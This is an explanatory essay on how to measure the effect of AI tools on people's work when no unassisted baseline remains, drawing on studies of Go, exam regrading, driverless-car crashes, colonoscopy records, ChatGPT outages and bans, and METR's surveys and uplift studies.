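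Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, scored more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a program that plays better than any person. For each position, KataGo chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the player's. The score was

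quality = 100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance after the player's move),

with both chances in per cent. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the player scores 97.

Quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen earlier in the records. Those novel moves improved by about 1.1 points after AI arrived, and other moves by about 0.6. These are average gains per move, and they can add up because each player makes about 30 of the 60 opening moves studied.

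The players seem to have done more than memorise the programs' moves, because quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It also rose between moves 21 and 50, and almost every game had reached an unprecedented sequence by move 21.

Professionals study with AI but play their official games without it, so their recent scores are a form of U₁ and their older scores are a form of U₀. No group of professionals avoided AI, so there is no C. The long flat trend partly makes up for this, since there is little reason to think that players would have suddenly improved in 2017 without AI. The trend is much better evidence than a single earlier measurement would be.

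Using an engine as the judge carries some risk. If KataGo overrates a style that players have copied from similar programs, their scores will rise more than their real strength. This matters less in Go than it would elsewhere, because KataGo demonstrably wins. Weather forecasts are also easy to score long afterwards, using records such as storm tracks, but most office work has no engine or comparable record to show what the right answer was.

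### Why old grades are not enough

The grades that people gave old work at the time are an unreliable baseline because graders' standards drift. The review *Low‐risk prostate lesions* describes a study by Albertsen of prostate biopsies that pathologists had graded between 1990 and 1992 using the Gleason score, which rates how abnormal the tissue looks. When a specialist graded the same biopsies again in 2002–2004, 171 of the 454 that had originally scored 6 got a higher score. The tissue was the same, so comparing the original grades with new patients' grades would have suggested that cancers were becoming more serious. Part of the change may reflect one specialist's views rather than a general shift, but either would distort the comparison.

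Blind regrading avoids this problem. The organiser mixes old and new work, removes dates, names and earlier marks, and puts everything in the same format. The same people then grade all of it without knowing which work is old, so if they are harsher than the graders of ten years ago, they are harsher on both sets.

Jones, Wheadon and colleagues used this method in *Fifty years of A-level mathematics* to find out whether standards had fallen in the exams that many English school leavers take. The exam regulator's archive held only 66 suitable scripts, from 1964, 1968, 1996 and 2012. One researcher rewrote every answer by hand and typeset all the questions again so that the print and handwriting would not reveal the date.

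The graders were 20 doctoral students in mathematics from various countries, who mostly did not know the exams. Each saw 250 pairs of answers and decided which student was the better mathematician. People are more consistent at comparing two things than at marking one alone. The researchers turned the 5,000 decisions into a score for each answer, using the Bradley–Terry model:

chance that judges prefer answer i to answer j = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ),

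where θ (theta) is the quality of an answer. If two answers differ by 1 on this scale, judges should prefer the better one about 73% of the time.

Students with a B in 1996 or 2012 were judged to be at about the level of students with an E, the lowest pass, in the 1960s. The study found no sign of a decline between 1996 and 2012. None of the judges guessed the study's purpose when asked afterwards.

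In a follow-up experiment, the researchers wrote perfect answers to all the questions, as if one student had taken every exam, and 18 of the judges compared them. The perfect answers from the 1960s papers again came out ahead. Jones and colleagues find this reassuring because it shows that judges were not simply favouring students who had easy questions and answered them fully. But it also means that judges gave credit for harder questions. The study therefore shows that the 1960s students produced more impressive mathematics, but it doesn't show whether students in 2012 could have done the same if their exam had required it. In the grants office, regraders could likewise mistake a more demanding report template for more capable staff.

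The judges also applied today's values. In an earlier comparison, graders marked scripts from 1963 by the criteria of 1973 and gave students no credit for topics that had since left the syllabus. Hiding the date from graders does not remove this bias, because they still have current ideas about what good work looks like.

Jones and colleagues had no scripts from the 1970s or 1980s, so they could not say when the decline happened. Regrading is also slow. Old scripts are scarce and expensive to standardise, so Jones, Foster and Hunter later tried using the exam papers alone in *Comparing examination standards without graded candidate scripts* (2022). They still had to typeset the papers again.

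AI makes blinding harder because retyping a report hides its font but not its prose style, and many graders think they can recognise chatbot text. Graders who dislike it will score assisted work too low, and those impressed by its fluency will score it too high. After grading, the organiser can ask graders to guess whether each piece is old or new. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed, and it may be better to grade only the decision and a bare list of the reasons.

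### One sentence from 1980

Exam scripts also make a good baseline because students write them under supervision and without aids. The exam organisation Cambridge Assessment has used them to compare the English of 16-year-olds since the 1990s. In *Variations in aspects of writing in 16+ English examinations*, Elliott, Green and colleagues (2016) added scripts from 2014 to earlier samples from 1980, 1993, 1994, 2004 and 2007.

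The 1980 sample shows how a decision about storage can limit research decades later. Only the fourth sentence of each student's composition was kept, so researchers could count spelling mistakes and punctuation marks but could not study paragraphs or how well a story held together. From 2007 they used 100 words from each script and also analysed whole texts. They went back and did the same with the 2004 scripts, but could not do so with those from 1980.

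The researchers also had to match the tasks. They used stories because the 1980 question asked for free, creative writing, and they rejected tasks such as writing a blog, which would have invited informal language. For 2014 they found a suitable question in a different qualification. Some independent schools also used that qualification, so the 2014 students may have differed slightly from earlier ones.

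The researchers used grades only to rank students within a year, not to compare students across years. They compared the top students of 1994, for example, with the top students of 2004. They counted errors and other features, which depend less on a grader's standards than an overall mark does. Four experienced teachers coded the 2014 scripts, and all four coded the same 21 scripts so that the researchers could check how far they agreed. The researchers considered agreement poor if it was below 0.65, on scales where 1 is perfect.

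Students in 1994 made nearly three times as many spelling mistakes as those in 1980, though mistakes did not exceed 5% of words in any year. Tes' *Low-attaining teenagers 'make more spelling mistakes than 30 years ago'* reports that by 2014 weaker students were still making more mistakes than in 1980, and that students of all abilities were using simpler sentences. A researcher with only the 1980 sample and a new one could easily blame AI for a change that was complete by 1994.

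### Human drivers as the benchmark for driverless cars

Researchers use crash records, which are an archive of outcomes rather than of finished work, to judge whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers. The main obstacle is that people and companies report different things. US regulators required companies to report even trivial contact involving a driverless car from 2021 until June 2025, when they set minimum damage thresholds. In 2019, people didn't report more than half of American crashes to the police, including about a third of those with injuries.

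Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, dealt with this by reading the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024. They excluded about a quarter, such as incidents in car parks or with a person driving. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each of the remaining 736 to the police, and the answer was yes or maybe for 22%.

On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles in the same urban areas and years, excluding motorways, which Waymo did not yet use. The result depends heavily on the sorting, because fewer than a fifth of the reports about Waymo's driverless cars passed the test. Counting every report would have given Waymo roughly seven crashes per million miles, which is higher than the human rate.

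The human figure also varies by place, from 2.40 in San Francisco to 4.63 in Phoenix. Reporting laws may explain part of the difference, since drivers in Arizona have to report damage above $300 and drivers in California only above $1,000. The figure includes drunk and distracted drivers, so, as Teoh and colleagues note, it measures how people actually drive rather than how well a person can drive.

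Those people increasingly have help from equipment that warns of a crash or brakes automatically. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which studies insurance claims, expected the share of registered US vehicles with front automatic emergency braking to grow from 18% in 2021 to 43% in 2026 (HLDI, 2022). It later predicted that by 2028, 55% would have a system that warns of a frontal crash, brakes, or does both (HLDI, 2024). According to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026), the institute has since found significantly fewer claims for cars with such features.

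Suppose unaided drivers hit the car in front once per million miles and automatic braking halves that rate (both crash figures are invented). If 18% of cars have automatic braking, the average rate is 1 − 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.91 crashes per million miles. If 43% have it, the rate is about 0.79, so the benchmark improves by 14% even though people drive no better than before.

For a city deciding whether to admit driverless taxis, today's assisted drivers are the right comparison, because the taxis would replace them. A researcher who wants to know how well people drive unaided could study older crashes, but older cars and roads differ in other ways. It would be better for each crash record to state which driver-assistance systems the car had. Many people still drive without automatic braking, so researchers can still compare them with people who have it, although those without it tend to own older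 cars.

### A health-record study that missed most adenomas

Large archives can be badly misleading when they weren't created to measure performance. *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (GI & Hepatology News, 2026) describes a study in which Muhammad Ali Butt and colleagues used electronic health records from dozens of US health systems to compare colonoscopies from 2015–2019, before AI was common, with others from 2022–2025. They matched more than 1.5 million patients in each period on age, illnesses and the reason for the examination.

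The records showed adenomas in 1.8% of patients in the first period and 3.6% in the second. Neither figure can be a true detection rate, because the Veterans Health Administration itself measured a rate of around 51% without AI devices. Even at their lowest point, the Polish endoscopists found adenomas in 22% of patients.

The missing adenomas were probably never recorded in a searchable form. A pathologist identifies a growth as an adenoma some days after an endoscopist removes it, often in a written report. Studies of this size usually rely on diagnosis codes, which hospitals enter largely for billing. These codes may show only that the patient had a polyp, or may omit the growth.

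An undercount would distort the comparison mainly if it differed between the two periods. Suppose that endoscopists found adenomas in 36% of patients throughout, but the records captured 5% of those cases in the first period and 10% in the second. The database would show the reported rates of 1.8% and 3.6% even though detection had not improved. A sample of more than three million patients does not prevent this. Reading a few hundred full patient files from each period would help to estimate the share of adenomas that the codes captured. Dividing the recorded rate by that share gives an estimate of the true detection rate.

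The study also found 47% fewer cancers in the second group between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy (0.11% of patients compared with 0.21%). Everyone in the first group had 36 months of follow-up, but a patient examined in 2025 could not have had that by the time Butt presented the results in May 2026. If examinations were spread evenly over the four years and the data ended in December 2025, the second group would have completed only about 56% of the period on average. If cancers also appeared at a steady rate, the shorter follow-up alone would reduce the recorded cancers by about 44%, unless the researchers adjusted for it.

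The study compared two periods, not patients whose doctors used AI with patients whose doctors did not. Even so, HMP Global's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC* (2026) reports that the researchers linked AI use to "nearly 50% lower interval CRC", meaning colorectal cancer found between examinations. Butt was more careful in the interview with GI & Hepatology News, calling the result "a temporal association, and not causation" and listing other changes, including campaigns to improve quality, greater awareness of detection targets and new guidelines on follow-up.

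### Skills surveys of whole populations

The Survey of Adult Skills is the nearest thing to an archive of unassisted work for a whole country. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs it to test literacy, numeracy and problem solving. Its second cycle covered about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. People took the test at home on a tablet with an interviewer present, so few could have consulted a chatbot.

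Although the survey's published results are dated 2023, interviewers started work in September 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Some participants therefore took the test before chatbots were widely available. The rest took it within months of the release, when few people had used chatbots long enough for their reading or arithmetic to suffer. The survey is close to a pre-exposure baseline, and a researcher who wants a stricter one can check the interview dates in each country.

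It is a baseline only for general skills. A test of whether someone can understand a short article or compare prices is weak evidence of how well a lawyer drafts a contract. Literacy had also already fallen in several countries in the decade after the first cycle, so a further fall in the next cycle would not by itself be evidence that AI had harmed it.

### Text from before late 2022

Collections of ordinary writing are harder to date reliably. People often compare writing from before ChatGPT to low-background steel. Steelmaking uses large amounts of air, and after the first nuclear test in July 1945 the air contained radioactive fallout, so makers of sensitive radiation detectors looked for older steel, some of it from sunken warships. Such writing is similarly valuable to anyone who needs to know that a person wrote it.

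Unlike fallout, machine-written text does not decay. New steel is now clean enough for most purposes because fallout levels fell after countries stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Machine-written text can also get into old collections when someone edits a web page that still displays its original date, so researchers need a copy that an archive saved at the time.

Work archived before late 2022 may also contain AI-generated text. Companies were already selling writing tools based on GPT-3, and machine translation had been filling web pages for years.

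In September 2024, Robyn Speer announced that there would be no more updates to wordfreq, a database of how often words occur in more than 40 languages. Speer said that so much of the web now came from language models that it no longer showed how people use words, and also blamed Twitter and Reddit for restricting access to their data. The database still works as a record of usage up to about 2021, but nobody can extend it in the same way.

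Dated text can also help to estimate contamination. Suppose a detector flags 3% of a company's reports from 2019 as AI-written, which must all be false alarms. It flags 90% of reports that the company knows a chatbot wrote, and 29% of this year's. The share that AI wrote this year is then about

(0.29 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) ≈ 30%.

The estimate assumes that people still write as they did in 2019. If staff have picked up phrases from chatbots, the detector will raise more false alarms now, and the 30% estimate will be too high.

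### AI graders and models that have seen the answers

Teoh and colleagues call their own method unsustainable because reading thousands of old files by hand takes so much work. A language model can do it with much less labour, but it may not grade as a careful person would. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 classify the same kind of driverless-car reports and checked its answers against facts that the companies had entered separately. The model got the type of crash right 74% of the time, but it recognised only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the driverless car had hit the other vehicle. It tended to follow the companies' written descriptions of events, even though it was instructed to go by where the vehicles had touched.

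Jang also edited 50 of the reports in ways that should not have affected whether a reasonable person would call the police. The model's answer changed in 18% of these cases, and in 14% when the only edit was to the company's name. An office that uses AI to regrade old work should therefore hide who wrote it, as it would from human graders, and have people grade a random part of the archive as a check. Otherwise it may measure how closely its staff's writing resembles writing the model rates highly.

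A grader cannot recover information that was left out of the written record. In Jang's data, 46% of the crashes with a named police force were classified as not worth reporting because the written description did not mention the police.

Archived cases can also be used to test AI by comparing its decisions with the old human ones. But a model's training data may include the cases and their outcomes, so its answers could partly reflect memorization. Newer cases would avoid this problem, but people may have used AI to judge them. The best material is old work that was never public, such as the grants office's own files. The Go study avoids the training-data problem because KataGo learned by playing against itself.

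### Missing effort and compulsory deletion

A finished report doesn't show how long it took, how many drafts came before it, or whether a colleague had to fix it. An archive can therefore support claims about quality much better than claims about speed, and speed is often the main reason for buying an AI tool. The times at which someone opened and closed a file are a poor measure of working time because they include breaks. Firms that bill by the hour have better records, though their timesheets show the work they charged for, which may not exactly match the work people did.

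Privacy law may require the office to delete the archive before anyone considers using it as a baseline. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart require organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it. Both allow longer storage for research and statistics, with safeguards, and neither covers truly anonymous data. But a grant application that describes one small charity is hard to anonymise, and removing every detail about the caseworker also removes the experience that graders need to know about. Recording that experience as a range, such as five to ten years, is a reasonable compromise.

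Routine deletion can also bias what is left. Suppose the grants office keeps paid applications for seven years, for the auditors, but deletes rejected ones after two. Three years after the tool's launch, the only applications left from before it are approved ones, so nobody can find out how often staff turned down sound applications. To prevent this, the office would have to draw a random sample of paid and rejected applications before the two years are up, remove the personal details, and record its legal grounds for keeping the sample.

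## What can be recovered once nearly everyone uses AI?

Suppose the grants office kept no archive and no holdout group, and all forty caseworkers have used the tool for years. The office can still measure A, and can measure U₁ by switching the tool off, but it can no longer measure C, the score of people who worked through the same years without the tool. Researchers have tried several substitutes for C, but most measure something else.

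### Outages and bans

An outage or a legal ban takes a tool away from keen and reluctant users on the same day, so users don't choose whether they lose access. *Beyond Code* (2025), a study of Italy's ban on ChatGPT, gives this as a reason to study sudden loss of access instead of gradual adoption. But the people who lose the tool are used to it, so the comparison gives A − U₁, which can overstate the tool's effect.

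An outage can also make a useful tool appear to have no effect. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) cites a finding by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that customer-support agents who had used their AI tool for several months kept up their faster pace when it went down. They had apparently learned from the tool, so U₁ was close to A even though the tool had made them faster.

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban late that month. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) used difference-in-differences to compare Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with users in Austria, France and Spain. The data covered more than 36,000 people for four working days before the ban and four after it. Overall output did not change significantly, but Italians closed fewer issues (reported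 bugs and requests). Their daily chance of closing one fell by 0.45 percentage points, about a third of the average.

Less experienced users, those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, though the effect then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that novices may have lost time to answers they could not recognise as faulty, or that ChatGPT may have distracted them.

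*Beyond Code* reports that the same ban reduced productivity by 6.4%, with a recovery when access returned, and points out that the other study covered a very short period. Neither result shows what happens to someone who loses all AI help, because GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard were still available, and Italians' searches for software to get round the ban rose sharply. Many of the developers had probably never used ChatGPT. If, for illustration, only a quarter of them used it and lost access, a 6.4% fall across all developers would mean an average fall of about 26% among those users.

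The ban did have one advantage over a ban today. ChatGPT was only four months old, so its users had had little time to lose skills, and their U₁ was probably still close to C.

Wu provides much newer evidence, from a registry of 5,868 AI service incidents at 30 providers in 2025 and 2026. Wu matched the incidents with public records from Ethereum, a blockchain on which people run automated trading programs. These records show when people release new programs and when existing programs trade. The table gives the estimated effect of an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic on the number of accounts releasing a new trading program.

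| Day | Releases relative to the usual rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the disruption | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.69 |

Existing programs kept trading as usual. Wu also counted all the programs the same operators released, most of them unrelated to trading, and found that the number of accounts releasing any program did not fall. A general slowdown on those days is therefore an unlikely explanation.

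The drop is harder to interpret as evidence about unassisted work. The rise on the third day could be chance, but it fits developers putting work off until the AI came back, and a developer who waits produces no unassisted work to measure. Over all four days, releases were about 15% lower, with an interval from almost no change to a 31% fall. The fall of a third on the first day could mean that everyone worked more slowly without AI, or that a third of the developers stopped while the rest switched to another supplier. The blockchain does not record which AI service anyone uses, so Wu cannot distinguish these explanations.

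A laboratory experiment can provide the control group that an outage lacks. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) randomly assigned 61 students to do creative tasks for a week with or without ChatGPT. When the first group lost access, the researchers could compare its unaided work (U₁) with the control group's (C). The first group's gain in creativity disappeared, but its ideas remained more alike. Anyone repeating the experiment now would struggle to find students who had not already used a chatbot for years, so the new control group would have gone without one only for that week.

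### Paying people to stop using AI

Outages are too short to show how people work once they have adjusted to losing a tool. Researchers could instead pay people to go without AI for a month, but this may be expensive. In a survey that METR ran in early 2026, the median technical worker said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for one month. METR considers this weak evidence. The question was hypothetical, an AI model estimated the salaries, and some people named sums larger than they were likely to earn.

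The answers still show why a fixed payment would bias the result. If people would give up AI for the amount in their answers, an offer of 29% of salary would recruit about half of them, the half who value AI least. Suppose that going without AI lowers that half's scores by 10 points and the other half's by 26. The study would report a loss of 10 points, when the average for everyone is 18.

METR suggests asking the question again and, with some probability, actually taking away people's AI for a month. A standard method has each person name the lowest payment they would accept to give up AI, then draws an amount at random. If the amount is at least as high as their price, they receive it and give up AI. Otherwise they keep AI. People gain nothing by lying, because the price they name affects only whether they give up AI, not how much they receive for it.

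The draw would also create a randomised comparison, since chance decides which of two people with the same price loses AI. But people with very high prices would hardly ever lose it, so the study would still provide little evidence about the heaviest users. Everyone who gave up AI would provide another measurement of U₁, though some lost habits might have returned after a month.

Asking people to describe a period without AI takes much less effort than scoring the work they do without it. Knowledge workers kept diaries of such a period for *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026). Diaries can reveal which tasks people find hard or put off, but someone still has to score the work to find out how well they did it.

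### Comparing users with people who never adopted AI

The people who have never used a tool are the only remaining source of C, but they are seldom typical. Suppose three of the forty caseworkers never started using the tool, and those who did score 84. If the three are veterans who score 80, the comparison suggests that the tool adds 4 points. If they have lost interest in the job and score 68, it suggests 16. Their scores from before the launch would help, but only if they and the users would have improved at the same rate without the tool.

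Some researchers compare heavier users with lighter ones instead. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study that ran an AI-code detector over more than 80 million changes to public software projects between 2019 and 2024. The researchers compared different levels of AI use by individual developers and found that AI use was associated with a 2.4% rise in the number of changes they made. But developers decide for themselves when to use AI, and may use it more in weeks when they have a lot of easy code to write.

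Detectors also put people in the wrong group. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's rollout of two such agents, warns that indirect signs of AI use produce errors in both directions. If a tenth of the apparent users work without AI and a fifth of the apparent non-users use it, a true difference of 10 points between users and non-users is measured as 10 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 7 points.

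### Using an older model as the comparator

Few people object to an experiment in which everyone gets AI. In its November 2026 pilot, METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program for fine-tuning (further training) an AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast (8 / 4.4).

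In METR's earlier trial, developers held back the work that AI helps with most. The pilot prevented this by fixing the task, but results from a single task are weak evidence about other research. The pilot also compares one value of A with another, and doesn't estimate U₀, U₁ or C.

It is tempting to join such comparisons together, since each new model can be tested against the one before. The total speed-up over unassisted work would be

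total = S₁ × S₂ × S₃ × …,

where S₁ is the speed-up from the first model compared with no AI, S₂ is the speed-up from the second model compared with the first, and so on. Suppose researchers find that S₂ is 1.5 and S₃ is 1.8, which multiply to 2.7. If the first model made people 1.5 times as fast, the total is about 4. If it slowed them down as much as AI did in METR's first trial, S₁ is 1 / 1.19, or 0.84, and the total is about 2.3. No later comparison can settle which is right, because none of them includes anyone working without AI.

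Measuring S₁ now would not fix the chain, because the people working without AI would be used to having it. Someone had to measure S₁ while unexposed people were available, on tasks like those in the later comparisons. The ratio can also depend on the target. People with Fable 5 matched an eight-hour result in 55% of the time, but might need 80% of the time to match a two-hour one. Errors also build up across links, so if each link could be wrong by a factor of 1.2 either way, a chain of four independent links could be wrong by a factor of about 1.44.

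A LessWrong post, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, proposes estimating the first link instead. For example, someone working without AI in 2022 would have needed an estimated 80 hours to write a basic JavaScript interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Researchers would time people doing the same job with each new model, at a cost of roughly $10,000 for 50 one-hour tasks. This would be a cheap way to compare models, but if the interpreter would really have taken 40 hours, every speed-up calculated from the 80-hour estimate would be twice as large as it should be.

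### Comparing progress with its past pace

An organisation can also compare its current output with its past output, which is roughly A − U₀. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to judge how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, studying internal data and holding about fifteen interviews.

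Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on its main measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The index combines results from many benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

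The choice of models matters because Anthropic has some that it has not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate.

Anthropic's researchers were already using AI tools before October 2025, so even a precise figure would not compare their pace with AI to their pace without it. The 1.9 could therefore understate AI's total contribution, while also including improvements unrelated to AI.

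METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, progress went from 1 to 1.9 times the old pace, and AI contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Applying the same 80% to the lowest and highest estimates puts AI's contribution between 0.08 and 1.52.

That 80% had to be a judgement because no part of Anthropic was working without AI for comparison. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and that an unusually slow earlier period or models tuned too closely to the benchmarks could have inflated the estimate. Outsiders cannot repeat METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the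 evidence METR found most informative. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

Much can depend on such a judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

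Past output has the same weakness for individual researchers. Anthropic reported that contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. A note published by METR (2026) converts this into an estimate of how much more each researcher achieves overall. In the simplest version of its model, researchers divide their time between coding and other work as they did before, and their output rises by a factor of

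R = 8^β,

where β is the share of their time that they spent coding before AI. If β is a half, R is about 2.8. If it is a quarter, R is about 1.7. The note's author, Thomas Kwa, concludes that the true figure is plausibly above 2. But the calculation treats the extra code as being as useful as the old code, which a count of merged code can't confirm.

### Banning AI from part of the work

Researchers can ban AI from only the part of a job they want to measure. In *TasteVal*, experts designed the experiments without AI, and an AI model wrote the code. The experts competed with AI systems that had the same coding model and the same limits of 40 hours of computing on one processor and 120 hours in total. The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best system, Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

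A partial ban measures U₁ for one part of the job. Many of the experts had recently worked at leading AI companies and universities and had probably used AI to plan experiments before, so their judgement may already have changed. The researchers also used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. With three equally able people per task, the best score would typically be about 0.85 standard deviations above the average. This baseline is a demanding standard for an AI system, but it overstates how well a typical expert does.

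The parts of a job can also be hard to separate. *TasteVal* used two more AI models to check that neither side was doing the other's work. If the grants office had its tool summarise applications and its caseworkers make the decisions, a summary that left out an excessive staff cost would lower the caseworkers' scores, even if they would have noticed the cost in the full application.

### Asking people what AI does for them

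METR's survey covered 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how it worded the question.

Estimates of AI's effect on speed and on value can differ because AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose a researcher using AI spends 20 hours of a week on an analysis that would have taken 30 hours by hand, and the other 20 on a data dashboard that would have taken 90. The researcher did 120 hours of work in 40, which is three times the speed. But without AI, nobody would have spent 90 hours on the dashboard. If it is only as useful as 30 hours of ordinary work, the week produced as much value as 60 hours of ordinary work, or 1.5 times as much as a 40-hour week without AI.

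Records of AI use lead to the same overestimate, since they include jobs that people took on only because AI had made them quick. In a study listed in METR's *Notes*, Amy Deng used 5,305 transcripts of METR staff's sessions with a coding agent to find an upper limit on the productivity gain.

People also misjudge how long the work would have taken without AI. The developers in METR's first trial, who took 19% longer with AI but thought it had saved them 20%, overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of 1.19 / 0.80, or about 1.5. Dividing the survey's threefold speed-up by 1.5 would reduce it to about twofold, but the factor may be quite different with today's tools. Someone who last worked without AI two years ago has less to compare with than those developers did, so their guess could well be worse.

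Other results from the survey also suggest that people overestimate their gains from AI. Respondents recalled a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025, around the time that METR's trial found a slowdown among the developers it studied. Seven people gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could look at public work by two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

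Surveys inside AI companies have similar problems. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised a survey Anthropic had used in a risk report, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat that October, some staff estimated the speed-up at as much as 12 times. METR gave these answers little weight because people had not thought about them for long.

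Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a way to test a claimed fourfold productivity gain. If the claim were true, Anthropic would be just as happy to give up all AI assistance in exchange for its technical staff being able to do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Redwood Research thought a gain that large very unlikely.

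Even a carefully worded question may measure the wrong quantity. In one question, METR asked how many replacements a team would need if the replacements were "people just like you (same skills, same knowledge)" but had no AI. A caseworker whose skills had declined would have to imagine replacements with the same decline. Even a perfectly accurate answer would compare A with U₁, so the office would still not know C.

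## Which decisions need an unassisted baseline, and which do not?

The grants office has no good way to recover C, but that matters only if a decision depends on C. The office may want to know whether to renew the licence, what will happen when the tool fails, or whether its staff can still catch the tool's mistakes. These questions require different comparisons.

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, make the comparator depend on the purpose. They define the utility of an AI system as

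utility = a person's capability after using the system − the person's capability in a reference state.

To find out whether a tool has permanently changed someone's ability, an evaluator would use a reference state from before the person first used it. To find out how much the tool helps at a given time, the evaluator would use the person's unassisted ability at that time. For a caseworker who has had the tool for a year, these reference states are U₀ and U₁ respectively. Neither gives the tool's true effect, because neither is C.

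### The case for a baseline

Without some unassisted comparison, an organisation cannot tell a useful tool from a useless one that its staff have come to depend on. In either case, the staff could honestly say they would struggle without it.

An organisation also needs people who can spot the tool's wrong answers. In Shi and colleagues' oversight data, people who saw a model's suggestions did worse at this than those who worked alone. An employer that relies on human review as a safeguard is therefore assuming that its reviewers can judge well without the tool, and few employers have tested this.

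Some safety rules define danger by comparison with a world without AI. Applying such a rule precisely requires knowing what people could do in that world.

### The case for comparing with current practice

If staff will always have an AI tool, an office choosing between two tools needs only the assisted score for each. No score from unaided caseworkers could change its choice, and the effect of having a tool at all is mostly of historical interest. Medical researchers use similar reasoning when they test a new drug against the best existing treatment instead of no treatment. Where assisted work is better, assigning a holdout group to work without AI may also harm patients or clients, which is the objection to such groups.

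Measurement also takes a lot of staff time. If all forty caseworkers took the test of 100 applications, at 34 minutes each, they would spend about 2,270 hours on it, more than one person works in a year. A test of 20 applications would still take them about 450 hours.

A manager could also use a file showing how quickly, accurately and confidently each person works to decide whom to dismiss. Replacing names with codes gives limited protection in an office of forty, where a manager may recognise someone from their years of experience. The office could reduce the risk by testing only a sample of staff, reporting only group averages and deleting individual scores on a fixed date. But once the scores were deleted, it could not track the same people over time.

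Baselines also go out of date. A score of 70 under last year's rules is weak evidence of how well unaided staff would apply this year's, and the grants office would need people working without the tool to produce a new baseline. This is a strong objection to relying for years on one test from before the launch, but a weaker one to using a concurrent control group, whose members also work under the new rules.

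Together these objections make a good case against measuring unassisted work everywhere. They are strongest where nobody would consider giving up the tool and a failure would do little damage.

### Buying or renewing a tool

Mondal and Bhardwaj describe an imaginary company deciding whether to give 5,000 engineers a coding assistant. The vendor reports that the assistant passes 89% of a set of coding tests and that engineers complete work requests 32% faster. The test result describes the software alone. The 32% figure could be informative, but the buyer needs to know who the faster engineers were compared with, because volunteers might have been faster even without the assistant. Mondal and Bhardwaj also want separate results for different groups, since junior engineers might finish sooner but learn less.

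A hospital system for detecting sepsis missed 67% of cases, despite strong results in internal validation. Finding this out required only patients' outcomes. Judging whether the system was useful also requires an unassisted comparison, because its usefulness depends partly on how many of the detected cases doctors would have spotted by themselves.

The choice of comparator can reverse a decision to buy. Suppose the grants office decides 20,000 applications a year, each extra correct decision is worth £15, and the licence costs £36,000 a year.

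| Comparator | Apparent gain | Apparent value per year |
|---|---|---|
| U₀, the staff before they had the tool | 14 points | £42,000 |
| U₁, the same staff with the tool switched off | 18 points | £54,000 |
| C, people who never had it | 10 points | £30,000 |

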